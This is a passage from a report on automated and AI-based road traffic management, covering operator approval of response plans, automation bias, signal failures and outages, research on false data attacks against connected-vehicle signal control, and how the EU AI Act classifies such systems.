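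The US 75 corridor in Dallas kept a stronger check on its software. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Elements of Business Rules and Decision Support Systems within Integrated Corridor Management*, the agencies there had prepared and approved more than 400 response plans in advance. When the software proposed one, a coordinator decided whether to use it. The local agencies then confirmed their own parts of the plan and could refuse some actions, such as changing their signals.

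After a year, the Dallas agencies switched the automatic system off. Operators had learned which plan it would recommend in which conditions, and the agencies did not think it was worth the cost of maintaining its data model. They kept using many of the plans by hand. Hardesty and Hatcher present this as proof that capable operators can manage with a simpler system. It also suggests that approving recommendations can build skill, at least when there are few plans to learn. But future operators will not have that year of practice with the software, and some current operators would still like the software back, along with a dedicated coordinator.

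### Reasons to decline a plan

Operators in Dallas rarely declined recommendations. An appendix to the same report, the Federal Highway Administration's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program*, also describes refusals in general as infrequent. Its examples of why an operator might refuse are a burst water main, children arriving at or leaving a school, and a local power or equipment failure. The list does not show how often operators refused for these reasons.

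Some of these reasons can become rules. San Diego's agencies were worried about sending traffic past schools, so in July 2014 they made routes near schools available during the summer holidays. The software can follow a school calendar, but it can't account for a water main that burst ten minutes ago unless someone reports it in the system.

The appendix also lists rules that software may leave out, such as streets closed to lorries or limits on what signs may display. An operator can catch a plan that sends lorries down a closed street, but if operators keep declining plans for the same reason, the agencies should correct the rules. The Federal Highway Administration's guide to business rules warns that a coordinator who regularly receives unrealistic plans will rely less on the system. The coordinator may then ignore good plans as well as bad ones.

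When one agency declines a recommendation, it also affects agencies further along the route. If a diversion passes through three cities and the middle one refuses to change its signals, the other two could send more traffic towards a junction that still has its ordinary timing. The simulation scored only the complete plan, so the software should test the remaining parts again before using them.

### What operators see, hear and remember

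Jones, Beach and colleagues (2021) studied what operators know beyond the sensor data at the traffic centre of a large American city (*Construction of Shared Situational Awareness in Traffic Management*). Four researchers each spent about four hours a week there in April and May 2019. They also interviewed seven operators, the centre's manager and three other city staff. The centre did not use San Diego's approval system, so the study shows what operators can contribute to a decision, but not how well they judge a machine's recommendations.

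Operators faced a wall of 36 live video feeds, chosen from about 250 cameras. They also heard emergency radio and could read partial dispatch records from the police and fire departments. These sources often disagreed or left out an incident's exact location. In one case, an operator identified the right incident because a car on camera was facing the wrong way. A detector might have registered a stationary vehicle but not which way it was facing.

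Much of an operator's skill is knowing which camera to check. The best view of a crash may come from a camera a block or two away, and even someone who grew up in the city has to learn which one. New operators train for about two months, reading procedures and then working alongside experienced colleagues. Operators usually leave after about two years, so a centre can lose this knowledge quickly unless it keeps a written record.

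Operators also know what other agencies are doing. The city's roadside crews can push a broken-down car out of the way, set out cones or close a lane, and their dispatchers often know things the cameras don't show. An operator who hears that a crew is about to clear the road may sensibly decline a one-hour diversion. The software would keep using the expected duration in its event record until someone changed it.

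Operators can also enter wrong information. During one busy hour with several incidents, an operator entered the camera's location on the public travel map instead of the crash's, and a caller noticed the discrepancy. A system like San Diego's might have planned a diversion around the wrong junction if it had received the same entry. After this mistake, the operators carefully read out and checked each other's actions. Having a second person was useful only because the two checked the facts rather than just agreeing on what to do.

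Operators may also have little attention left for approving a plan. During that hour, they were already answering calls, posting public messages, updating a database, deciding whether to alert city executives and working out which bus routes were affected, so an approval request would have been another interruption.

### What control-room experiments found

Automation can help operators find incidents. In the 1990s, US researchers built a simulated traffic centre with three operator workstations and moving images of Atlanta's roads. The Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors in Advanced Traffic Management Systems (ATMS)* (1996) reports that operators confirmed more incidents with automatic detection than by searching manually. They performed better when the detector responded quickly and found a high share of incidents. They also found incidents faster using cameras with preset views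 than cameras they had to aim themselves.

The summary gives the direction of these results but no figures, and the equipment is now 30 years old. The experiments support using software to draw an operator's attention to a location, but they did not test whether an operator would notice that a recommended diversion was wrong.

Real incidents are rare, so a useful alarm needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Suppose a detector checks 200 stretches of road every five minutes during an eight-hour shift, which makes 19,200 checks. If ten incidents occur and it detects 90 per cent of them, it raises nine correct alarms. A false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent adds 96 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real. At 0.05 per cent, nearly half would be real.

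A less sensitive detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more incidents. FHWA's control-room handbook advises accepting more false alarms when a missed event would be severe, but warns that too many can make operators respond slowly or ignore them. An authority could use a sensitive setting to bring up a camera view and a less sensitive one to sound an alarm or propose a diversion.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

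An operator who relies too much on automation can miss a crash because no alarm sounded, or approve a bad plan because the software recommended it. Both mistakes were possible in San Diego's system, since operators confirmed events and approved responses. The handbook lists overreliance, loss of skill and mistrust as risks of leaving operators out of the decision. Mistrust would lead operators to reject good advice. The handbook offers guidance for traffic centres and does not measure how often these problems occur there.

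The rarity of declines does not show whether operators check the plans. If one plan in 50 has a flaw that only a local operator could recognise, and a centre receives 25 plans a year, operators who check every plan perfectly still have about a 60 per cent chance of finding nothing to decline that year. In such a year, operators who approve everything without looking would have the same record. Nashville's evaluators faced a similar problem when they inferred from one operator's interview that people rarely changed recommendations.

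Jones and colleagues cite older studies of people working with complex equipment in other fields. London Underground controllers needed a shared picture of the current service to avoid wrong decisions and misleading announcements. Airline pilots used instruments and each other to keep track of more than one person could remember. These studies support giving traffic operators a shared view of the road, but they do not measure how often automation bias occurs in traffic centres. The settings also differ from road traffic, since pilots train for a narrower set of procedures and Underground trains, unlike cars, cannot leave their line to follow a navigation app.

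The handbook recommends that decision aids show the alternatives together and explain the automation's limits. To counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, it advises people to look for evidence that they are wrong. An operator reviewing a detour should therefore check a camera on the alternative route, where a problem would make the plan fail. Another view of the crash would only confirm the reason to respond.

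### When a diversion fills the other route

Drivers can make a correct recommendation wrong by following it. Suppose 1,000 drivers must choose between a partly blocked freeway and a parallel road. The freeway takes 20 minutes plus 0.02 minutes for each driver who uses it, and the parallel road takes 15 minutes plus 0.04 minutes for each driver who uses it.

| Drivers on the parallel road | Freeway time | Parallel road time | Average for all drivers |
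|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 min | 19 min | 36.1 min |
| 600 | 28 min | 39 min | 34.6 min |
| 417 | 31.7 min | 31.7 min | 31.7 min |

With 100 drivers on the parallel road, the freeway is 19 minutes slower, so the system recommends the parallel road. If 500 more drivers follow the advice, the parallel road becomes 11 minutes slower than the freeway, and the system recommends the freeway again. Switching back and forth gives an average trip of about 35 minutes, only slightly better than with no advice. Sending about 317 extra drivers to the parallel road would reduce the average to 31.7 minutes and keep the recommendation from reversing, although the 100 drivers already there would have a slower trip.

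The Tennessee Department of Transportation lists this oscillation as a risk for its own system on I-24, and says the advice could reverse in less than two minutes, leaving the operator with contradictory recommendations. In an earlier evaluation of a system called IMIS, the problem was so severe that the team had to correct it before continuing.

The Tennessee system produces recommendations in seconds, whereas a simulation needs minutes, but a recommendation based only on current speeds could reverse quickly. San Diego's one-hour simulation can predict that a detour will fill up, but it has to predict how many drivers will follow the signs while navigation apps redirect others. If the forecast is that 200 drivers will divert and 500 do, the detour may fail.

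Fixed limits can also cause a system to switch back and forth between plans. Under Dallas's published rules for major incidents, one plan used the frontage road beside the freeway if traffic there was moving faster than 20 mph. If the frontage road was slower than that and at least two lanes were affected, a larger plan added Greenville Avenue, provided traffic there was still moving faster than 20 mph. Diverted traffic could slow the frontage road from 22 to 18 mph and trigger the larger plan. If that plan then raised the speed to 22 mph, the smaller plan would apply again.

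A gap between the two thresholds would prevent this. The system could add Greenville Avenue when speed on the frontage road falls below 20 mph and remove it only when speed rises above 25 mph. Besides the minimum running time, San Diego used timers that kept equipment from joining another plan too soon. These measures make the advice steadier, but they can keep a bad diversion in place longer, so operators need a way to end one immediately.

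An operator who remembers the previous recommendation may wait instead of approving an obvious reversal. But slow approval can make oscillation worse. If the operator approves a detour after the freeway has started to recover, the detour sends more traffic onto a road that may already be full. Learned signal controllers caused the same problem in simulation when their commands took effect late.

### When approval is a real check

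An approval step protects drivers only if the operator has enough time to find a fault before the plan goes live. An authority could measure how long a careful review takes during a busy hour with two incidents, then set the timer to match. If the review takes longer than the plan stays useful, approving each plan is the wrong form of oversight. In the simulation before San Diego's launch, a signal response after 45 minutes produced half the benefit of one after 15. Agencies can save time by agreeing on routes and signal timings in advance, as Dallas did, so that the operator only has to check whether current conditions make them unsuitable.

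The operator also needs some information from outside the model. A useful screen would show the predicted delay with and without the plan, the age of the data, any readings the software had replaced with historical values, and live cameras on the detour. San Diego's project changed its score from person-hours to a scale of 0 to 100 and then to a percentage because users could not relate the numbers to real improvements. A percentage is easier to compare, but with "saves 40 of 1,000 person-hours" the operator could see both the size of the benefit and how much delay would remain.

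Besides accepting a recommendation, an operator should be able to correct the number of blocked lanes, reject one street, ask for another simulation and stop a plan that is already running. Someone also has to be responsible for the whole route, because each city can make a reasonable decision about its own signals and still leave drivers with an unworkable diversion. In San Diego, project partners met every week for most of 2014 to review events and settings. Those meetings gave people more influence over the system than approving a handful of plans would have, because a change to the minimum score affected every later recommendation.

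Operators get little practice when plans are rarely activated. If a centre has twelve operators and one plan goes live each month, each operator will approve about one a year. San Diego's users typically attended two training sessions of two hours each. Regular exercises with recorded incidents would give operators more experience, particularly if some of the recommended plans were wrong and operators also had to write a response without the software. An authority could then measure missed faults and response times without delaying real drivers.

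The default when no operator responds should depend on the likely consequences. A sign warning of a queue ahead may reasonably go live after a time-out, because an unnecessary warning usually does little harm. A detour past a school should require explicit approval. San Diego's settings could distinguish between types of equipment, but changing a signal can be harmless on one street and risky on another, so the default should also depend on the location and the action. If no one approves a change, the existing signal plan should continue unless it would send traffic into the hazard.

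## Failures and false data in live signal systems

Whether an operator, a stored plan or a learned policy chooses the next green, the command passes through several devices before a lamp changes. These devices stop the most dangerous errors, such as simultaneous greens for crossing streams of traffic. They do little about timings that are legal but wrong for the traffic, and they cannot detect false data behind a command.

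### From the timing program to the lamps

Software in the traffic management centre selects or adjusts timing plans, usually for many junctions at once. Checks at this level, like the safety guards in Nashville's speed-limit software, can reject a bad command before it leaves the centre, but a mistake they miss can reach hundreds of junctions.

The local controller is the computer in the cabinet beside each junction. It switches the phases and enforces the minimum greens, clearance times and barrier rule, regardless of commands from the central software. If the central software sends a command to end a green after 3 seconds and the minimum is 10, the green continues for another 7 seconds.

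This protection depends on correct settings. If an engineer enters a yellow of 2.8 seconds instead of the 3.2 calculated earlier for 30 mph, a driver within an 18-foot stretch of road can neither stop in time nor reach the junction before red, and the controller will repeat the error every cycle.

The conflict monitor guards against faults in the controller and its wiring. *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic* (2021), an answer to residents from Jefferson County, Colorado, explains that a monitor that detects a potential conflict makes the whole junction flash until a technician fixes the problem. Caltrans (2026) requires every signal in California to have an independent flasher, which staff can also start with a manual switch. The flashing must continue even if someone removes or switches off the controller, so the junction stays in a safe state during the repair.

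After a malfunction, signals should flash red on all approaches, according to the Texas transport department's guidance, *Flashing Operation*. During maintenance, the main road can flash yellow if it is much busier than the side street, but drivers may not expect mixed colours.

Flashing red is safe but slows traffic. In the earlier example of Webster's formula, the busiest lanes on the two roads carry 760 and 570 vehicles an hour. If drivers in those lanes take turns and one enters the junction every 4 seconds, only 900 of the 1,330 vehicles get through in an hour.

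The monitor checks the equipment but not what drivers see. Strong winds or a crash can turn a signal head so that its green faces the wrong road, while everything in the cabinet looks normal.

The monitor that checks for conflicting greens may also miss a signal that is stuck in a permitted state. In January 2026, a driver in Austin, Texas, reported a light that stayed red and skipped its turn, according to Austin 311's *Traffic Signal*, an entry in the city's log of service requests. The signal was stuck in preemption, a mode that interrupts normal timing for trains or emergency vehicles. City staff switched it to flashing mode themselves, presumably because no greens conflicted and so the monitor was not triggered.

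If the power fails and there is no backup battery, the lamps go dark and none of these devices can help. After storms cut power to signals in Virginia, the City of Alexandria told drivers to treat dark junctions as four-way stops.

### Timings that break no rule

Suppose a controller gives a side street its minimum green of 10 seconds in a 120-second cycle. By Greenshields's rule, about three cars get through each cycle, or 90 an hour. If 150 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 60 cars an hour, or 1,500 feet at 25 feet per car. Within an hour, it can block a junction a quarter of a mile back, where drivers cannot move even on green.

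Every minimum green and clearance time in this example is correct, and no greens conflict, so neither the local controller nor the monitor intervenes. A pedestrian who just misses the walk signal may wait nearly two minutes, and some people will cross on red. If a car hits one of them, the police will probably record the pedestrian's crossing as the cause rather than the signal timing.

An adaptive signal pilot on Highway 68 in Monterey County, California, had a milder problem. Average eastbound speed in the afternoon rose from 30.3 to 31.1 mph, but the smoother flow on the main road led to delays on side streets, Monterey County Now reports.

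### Montgomery County's central computer, November 2009

A central computer failure disrupted traffic across Montgomery County, Maryland, for two days. The computer dated from 1980 and controlled the signals second by second, according to the county's *ATMS Control*. Its functions included switching about 750 signals to longer greens for rush hour.

The Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic light meltdown highlights age of system* (2009) reports that the computer controlling Montgomery's traffic lights crashed just before midnight on Tuesday 3 November. Crews restarted it, but it crashed again by 3 a.m. They did not reconnect all the signals until 11 p.m. on Thursday, so the failure affected two morning and two evening rush hours.

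The traffic lights stayed on, but neighbouring signals were no longer synchronised and did not switch to rush-hour settings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery computers snarl morning commute again* (2010).

Even a modest mismatch between the signal plan and traffic can cause long queues. If demand at the junction in the Webster example rises by 30 per cent and the plan does not change, the busiest lane on the main road receives 988 vehicles an hour but can serve only about 923. After an hour, 65 vehicles are waiting in that lane, in a queue about 1,600 feet long. In Montgomery County, the loss of coordination between junctions would have added to the delay.

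County officials said the failure was not a safety issue because the lights had not gone out. They were right about the risk of conflicting green lights, but the newspaper gives no crash figures, and gridlock can delay ambulances.

Crews adjusted about 200 signals by hand, using reports from a traffic-spotting plane and bus drivers to find the worst jams. If each junction took 20 minutes including the drive, ten crews would have needed almost seven hours for 200 junctions, and the rush hour would have ended before they finished.

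Staff at the centre traced the fault to the connection between the computer and the signals. They tracked down a retired contractor to confirm their diagnosis, then replaced a part. On Thursday evening the county executive, Isiah Leggett, said most signals were responding again, although The Washington Times (2009) reports that some still needed individual attention.

Within about a month, the county had installed backup equipment at 200 junctions so that their signals could keep time without the central computer, and it planned to equip 200 more. Neighbouring signals must keep the same time to stay coordinated. If one clock is 15 seconds slow, a group of cars that should arrive on green waits 15 seconds at red.

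Emil Wolanin, the county's head of traffic engineering, said it was not worth investigating why the old equipment had failed, because it was at the end of its useful life. The computer caused another difficult morning commute in 2010.

The county had approved a $34 million replacement in 2007. After the crash, it moved the work needed to retire the old computer to the front of the schedule, according to Montgomery County's *Traffic Signal System Modernization* (2014), a budget document. The replacement also gave engineers more options for timing signals, because the old computer could not use many functions of the newer local controllers. The Washington Examiner's *New Montgomery County traffic system replaces room-size computer* (2012) reports that a new $25 million system had taken over by June 2012, more than two and a half years after the failure.

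In England, 51 per cent of signal assets have reached the end of their operational life, according to a 2026 estimate that Traffic Technology Today attributes to ITS UK, an industry association campaigning for more investment. A new controller added to such equipment would still depend on its old wiring, detectors and communications.

### Two outages in 2026

Montgomery County had another communications failure in June 2026, with a much smaller effect. A broken fibre-optic connection cut off the live view of about 450 signals, but they continued to run on schedule, according to the county's *Montgomery Update* (2026).

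The centre could no longer receive automatic reports of signal failures on that part of the network. With thunderstorms forecast, the county asked residents to phone the police non-emergency number if they saw a signal out. The repair was expected to take up to a few days. Until it was finished, operators could not assume that a junction was working just because no alarm had appeared.

A month later, an outage of Telstra's national mobile network affected an adaptive system in Australia. In the early hours of 8 July, South Australia's traffic centre lost contact with about 300 signals. InDaily's *Emergency calls, bill payments hit by Telstra outage* (2026) reports that the lights stayed on but used standardised timing, which may have delayed commuters. The centre regained contact with all of them later that day.

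According to AdelaideAZ's *Traffic management centre keeping 24-hour watch and control of movement*, the centre controls more than 700 signals with SCATS. During the outage, the disconnected junctions apparently lost SCATS's network-wide adjustments but could still run safely.

The same outage stopped regional trains, which need contact between drivers and controllers to run safely. A junction, by contrast, has its essential safety equipment in its own cabinet. In Science Media Centre's *Major Telstra outage hits phones, public transport, traffic lights, and card payments*, Paul Gardner-Stephens of Flinders University praised the traffic signals for falling back to a simpler sequence. He expected fewer vehicles to get through the affected junctions, but neither source gives a measurement.

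If a learned controller's policy runs on a central server, each local controller needs a stored plan that it can start without a command from the centre. The plan should also suit the time of day, because Montgomery County's signals still caused gridlock in 2009 even though they kept working.

A network fault put traffic lights out in many parts of Cork, Ireland, according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Most Traffic Lights Restored Across Cork City Following Network Outage*. The council restored some from its control room but had to send crews to others. An authority can test how its own signals would behave in a network failure by disconnecting one at a quiet time, with a technician present.

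Signals may also fail at the same time as the services that would normally help. When a government data centre in Hobart, Tasmania, had an outage, SCATS lost its connection to the city's signals. GovTech Review's *Server outage disrupted Hobart traffic system* reports that some health systems also went down and ambulance staff had to dispatch vehicles manually. A recovery plan that relies on another agency should allow for that agency's computers being down too.

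Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, recommends preparing degraded operations plans in its guidance *Transport Management Centre Responses to Intrusive System Change Outages* (2025). These plans set out how a centre will work while some of its systems are unavailable. The guidance also provides tools for assessing the effects of an outage and planning the recovery. For signals, a degraded operations plan could list the junctions that crews should visit first and the stored timings to use at each.

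### What the accident record can show

There is no well-known case of a serious accident caused by a learned signal controller. This is only weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because few have run on public roads and reporting is poor.

The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from news reports. Its entry *Bucharest Approves AI-Powered Smart Traffic Light System* (2026) covers a plan for 92 junctions with 305 cameras and 1,500 sensors. The entry lists malfunctions as a possible future risk and reports no harm so far. Because the monitor relies on news, it can include a large project before it starts but miss a minor crash or a long queue at one junction.

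Crash records have gaps too, as the camera footage from Nashville showed. Even when a crash is recorded, the record may not link it to the signal timing. If a driver runs a red light after waiting five minutes, investigators need the controller's log to confirm the length of the wait and find its cause.

Estimating the rate of rare accidents also requires a lot of operating time. If 100 junctions run a learned controller for a year without a serious accident, the true average across all 100 could still be as high as three a year, at 95 per cent confidence. The published trial of Traffic-R1 measured at most 15 evening peaks at ten junctions. That is at most 525 junction-hours, or about 22 days at a single junction, which is far too little to estimate that rate.

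Better evidence would come from recording near misses, unusually long waits, software overrides and switches to a backup plan, along with the controller's running hours. These events happen more often than serious accidents, so a problem would show up sooner.

### False commands and false vehicle data

Deliberate interference can affect the commands a signal receives or the traffic data used to choose them. University of Michigan researchers have studied both.

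Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014), in *Green Lights Forever*, examined a wirelessly networked signal system in use in the United States. With a road agency's permission, they gained control of signals in a network of nearly 100, according to MIT Technology Review's *Researchers Hack Into Michigan’s Traffic Lights* (2014). They blamed the security flaws on systemic failures by the designers. The result shows that an outsider could take control but does not measure the delay or danger that could follow.

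FHWA's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014) alerted state transport departments to the study the same month and advised them to harden the network between the traffic centre and the roadside. Hardening generally means configuring equipment to accept commands only from authenticated senders and encrypting those commands in transit. After an intrusion, a working conflict monitor would still prevent lasting conflicting greens, but not congestion from bad timings.

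In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) tested how false data affects I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that sets signals using data sent by connected vehicles. According to a summary by the security company Trend Micro, *Single Connected Car Can Trick Smart Traffic Lights Into Causing Intersection Clogging*, the department had installed I-SIG in places including Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California.

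In simulation, I-SIG normally reduced total delay by 27 per cent. False data from a single vehicle could then increase delay by 68 per cent, making it about 23 per cent higher than without I-SIG. With the false data, a fifth of cars took seven minutes to get through a junction that normally takes half a minute, according to Boing Boing's *US smart traffic flow systems vulnerability would allow a single car* (2018).

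A single vehicle can matter so much partly because a system with few connected vehicles has to estimate the rest of the traffic from them. If 5 per cent of vehicles are connected, each one represents 20 vehicles on average, compared with about one if 95 per cent are connected.

Chen and colleagues therefore recommend more robust algorithms for the period before 95 per cent of vehicles are connected, which could last three decades. They also recommend faster roadside computers, which would allow better signal settings, and checking vehicle data against sensors that the road authority controls.

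Keeping a signal system's control logic secret is not a reliable defence. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) evaluated false data attacks on I-SIG, assuming that an attacker has no access to its control logic but can learn to approximate it. In *Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System*, Xiang, Niu and colleagues (2021) worked on detecting such interference quickly, since congestion at one junction can spread to others. An authority could use a simulation to find the junctions where a disruption would spread furthest, then protect those first.

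### False data in forecasters and learned controllers

I-SIG does not learn its control rules by trial and error, so these percentages do not show how a neural network would respond. Earlier tests with accidental faults give some indication of that. Failed detectors made Hamad and colleagues' forecasts much less accurate. Random count errors caused long delays in Al Rafi and colleagues' simulations, although a second network that corrected the counts removed much of the delay.

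Neither study tested deliberately falsified data. Random errors partly cancel out across many detectors, but an attacker could make all the readings err in the same direction, so the tests probably understate the possible harm. A correction network trained on random errors might also leave plausible false values uncorrected.

A second source of data helps because it is harder to falsify two independent sources consistently. Suppose connected vehicles report a queue of 20 cars on a street that was empty five minutes ago. If detectors have counted six cars entering and five leaving since then, only one can still be there. The mismatch is a good reason to stop using both sources until an operator has checked a camera, because either could be wrong.

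Engineers can also limit how much any one data source can change the signals. For example, they might let vehicle data extend a green light by at most 4 seconds unless roadside detectors confirm the queue. A false report then does less damage, but the signals respond more slowly when the queue is real and the detectors miss it.

An operator can check a forecast against the historical average and the latest camera view. A forecast of 15 mph on a road where traffic normally moves at 60 mph, with no visible queue or reported incident, needs checking before it triggers a diversion. Rejecting every unusual forecast would be a mistake, though, because forecasts are most useful when traffic is unusual.

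### Detecting a failure and responding to it

Many failures are less dramatic than an intrusion. At another Austin junction in 2026, a broken detector caused the signal to give every direction a minimum green even when no vehicles were present. According to Austin 311, this could add delay until the repair team arrived. The fallback kept every approach moving but could not adjust to a queue.

Stale data can be harder to notice than a dead detector. If a feed freezes at ten vehicles per minute, the number still looks reasonable, and a controller will treat it as current unless the software checks its age.

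The table lists suitable responses. Not every signal system has all of these fallbacks, so an authority should test which its own equipment provides.

| Failure | Sign visible to an operator | Automatic fallback | Human action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead detector | Count stays at zero or the detector calls constantly, while a camera shows something else | Local controller gives the approach a set green each cycle | Check the queue on camera, adjust the green if necessary and order a repair |
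| Stale data | Time stamp stops advancing or the same values keep repeating | Software rejects readings past an age limit and switches to a stored plan | Restore the feed and compare it with a camera before resuming adaptive control |
| Lost communications | Junctions appear offline or their live view freezes | Local controller runs a stored plan for the time of day on its own clock | Get reports from crews, bus drivers or the public, and retime the worst junctions by hand |
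| Unusual demand | Queues grow although the equipment reports no fault | Adaptive control adjusts within its limits; fixed-time signals keep their plan | Find the cause, then choose a special plan or send officers to direct traffic |
| False data | Vehicle reports contradict detectors or cameras | Software excludes the suspect source and uses verified detectors or a stored plan | Isolate the source, save the logs and call security staff before reconnecting it |

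## European law on AI in road traffic control

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, treats some traffic control software as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal, but their suppliers must test and document them, and the authorities that use them must put trained people in charge of them. Point 2 of Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, covers AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. It is unclear whether that includes a program that retimes signals only to reduce congestion.

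### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The dates that matter for traffic control are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices, and a duty to build staff's knowledge of AI |
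| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus, with a new definition of "safety component" and a weaker staff duty |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency rules for chatbots |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III, including road traffic |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

For now, a traffic centre's main duty is to support the AI literacy of staff who operate AI systems. The centre does not have to guarantee that any staff member reaches a particular level.

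A high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers later copies of the same model. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. The "significant change" test is hard to apply to learned controllers because developers update them often. Retraining a policy with a different reward might count as a significant change, unlike repairing a display.

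### What counts as a safety component

A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them.

The Omnibus added two paragraphs to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation and similar functions. Paragraph 1b overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules just by calling its controller a congestion tool. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary from ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, mentions the exclusion but not the override, which could give suppliers false confidence that they are exempt.

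Article 6(3) separately exempts systems that fall under Annex III but pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The supplier must document its reasons and register the system. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that this exemption could be narrower than many suppliers expect.

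The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft in May, before the Omnibus changed the definition, and took comments until 23 July. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article from the software vendor Secure Privacy, says the final version is due by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national supervisors are likely to use them as a starting point.

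According to the draft, human involvement does not change whether a use falls under Annex III, and a supplier cannot make a system low-risk just by adding an approval step. San Diego's experience supports this, because plans there could take effect when an operator did not respond.

### Which road authorities the rules cover

The European Commission reads point 2 as covering only road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems that a member state has formally identified as critical under a 2022 directive on resilience. This excludes public bodies for which traffic management is not an essential part of their work. The same controller could therefore be high-risk on a national motorway network but not in a small town.

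A court might disagree. In the text of point 2, "critical" comes before "digital infrastructure" but not before "road traffic", which suggests that it covers all road traffic. But its heading is "Critical infrastructure", a term the Act defines by reference to the 2022 directive.

A critical entity does not have to reveal its status to suppliers. The Commission suggests that it can require compliance in its contracts instead. A town that the rules do not cover could also include this requirement in its contracts.

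### A forecaster that only informs

A model that shows operators the traffic speed expected in 30 minutes is probably not high-risk, because the draft excludes a traffic analytics platform that provides insights without directly triggering changes on the road.

The answer could change if the supplier sells the forecaster as a warning system for dangerous queues. The draft lists detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm as a safety function, and a program can do that without controlling a sign.

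A traffic forecasting system's classification could also change if its forecasts feed a signal controller, because the draft guidelines treat AI systems that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system. If the road authority connects the two itself, it may become the provider. The Act uses this term for whoever is responsible for developing a system and supplying it or putting it into use. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* similarly warns that users who modify or rebrand a high-risk system may become providers.

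Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must then share its documentation and the system's known failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An authority should check for such a clause before it connects the product.

### A tool that recommends timings to engineers

Google's Green Light fits the draft's exclusion for tools that do not directly trigger changes, because engineers enter its timings by hand.

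The argument for including such tools is that they output signal timings, which are much closer to control than a chart of traffic speeds. If engineers accept nearly every proposal, the software is in effect setting the signals, and the draft says that a human step does not change a system's purpose. The exemption for preparatory work may not apply either, because a proposal such as "take five seconds from phase 1" already contains most of the decision.

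The case for exclusion is much stronger for Green Light, where people implement the changes, than for software that puts a response plan into effect unless an operator objects in time. Such software triggers changes, so an authority should classify it as a controller.

### A controller that acts by itself

The draft's examples of high-risk AI include a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights in response, and a control system that gives some road users priority. A failure of the priority system could cause gridlock, block ambulances or make collisions more likely.

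The examples do not include variable speed limits, but the argument for including them is at least as strong. Nashville's signs are mainly meant to slow drivers before they reach a queue, which is a safety purpose regardless of what happens if the signs fail.

Controllers designed only to reduce delay are the hardest to classify. Their suppliers can point out that the draft excludes optimisation tools with no direct protective function, and that assessors following it should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. The conflict monitor and a stored timing plan are such backups.

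But neither would necessarily prevent a policy from giving a motorway exit too little green time, which could make a queue extend back into fast traffic. Paragraph 1b applies to the consequences of failure, so the supplier's aim of reducing delay would not matter.

The draft is inconsistent on this point. It excludes the analytics platform partly because traffic systems can function without it, yet it includes a monitor for heavy loads on weak bridges while noting that the bridges can be managed without the monitor. It also includes a live translation tool for transport staff, which affects safety less directly than a traffic light does. Whether congestion controllers are included depends on how directly a failure must endanger people, and neither the draft nor the Omnibus settles this.

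An authority that is a critical entity should plan for its system to be classed as high-risk, because the Commission's example describes that system almost exactly. If the system turns out not to be high-risk, the authority will have done some extra paperwork and testing, much of which a careful buyer would want anyway.

All of this assumes that the controller counts as AI under the Act. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so ordinary actuated signals are outside it. The status of SCOOT and Surtrac is less clear, because engineers wrote their models but the software searches for the best timings. The Omnibus includes "search and optimisation" in a list of AI technologies, which suggests that some systems of this kind could count. A policy trained by reinforcement learning clearly counts as AI.

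### What the provider must do

The Act states the provider's duties in general terms. For a signal controller, they could mean:

| Duty | Example for a signal controller |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable harms, such as a side street that never gets green, and test against limits set in advance |
| Data quality (Article 10) | Use training and test data that represent the roads where the system will run, including peak hours |
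| Logs (Article 12) | Automatically record events such as rejected commands and switches to a backup plan |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell the authority how accurate the system is and when it is likely to fail |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Show that the system withstands faulty detectors and false data |

None of these articles sets a maximum forecast error or a maximum wait at a red light. The provider chooses the accuracy measure and could pick an average that hides failures during crashes.

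Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

Providers of road traffic systems assess their own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. A road authority should therefore run its own acceptance tests.

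### Human oversight under Article 14

The provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
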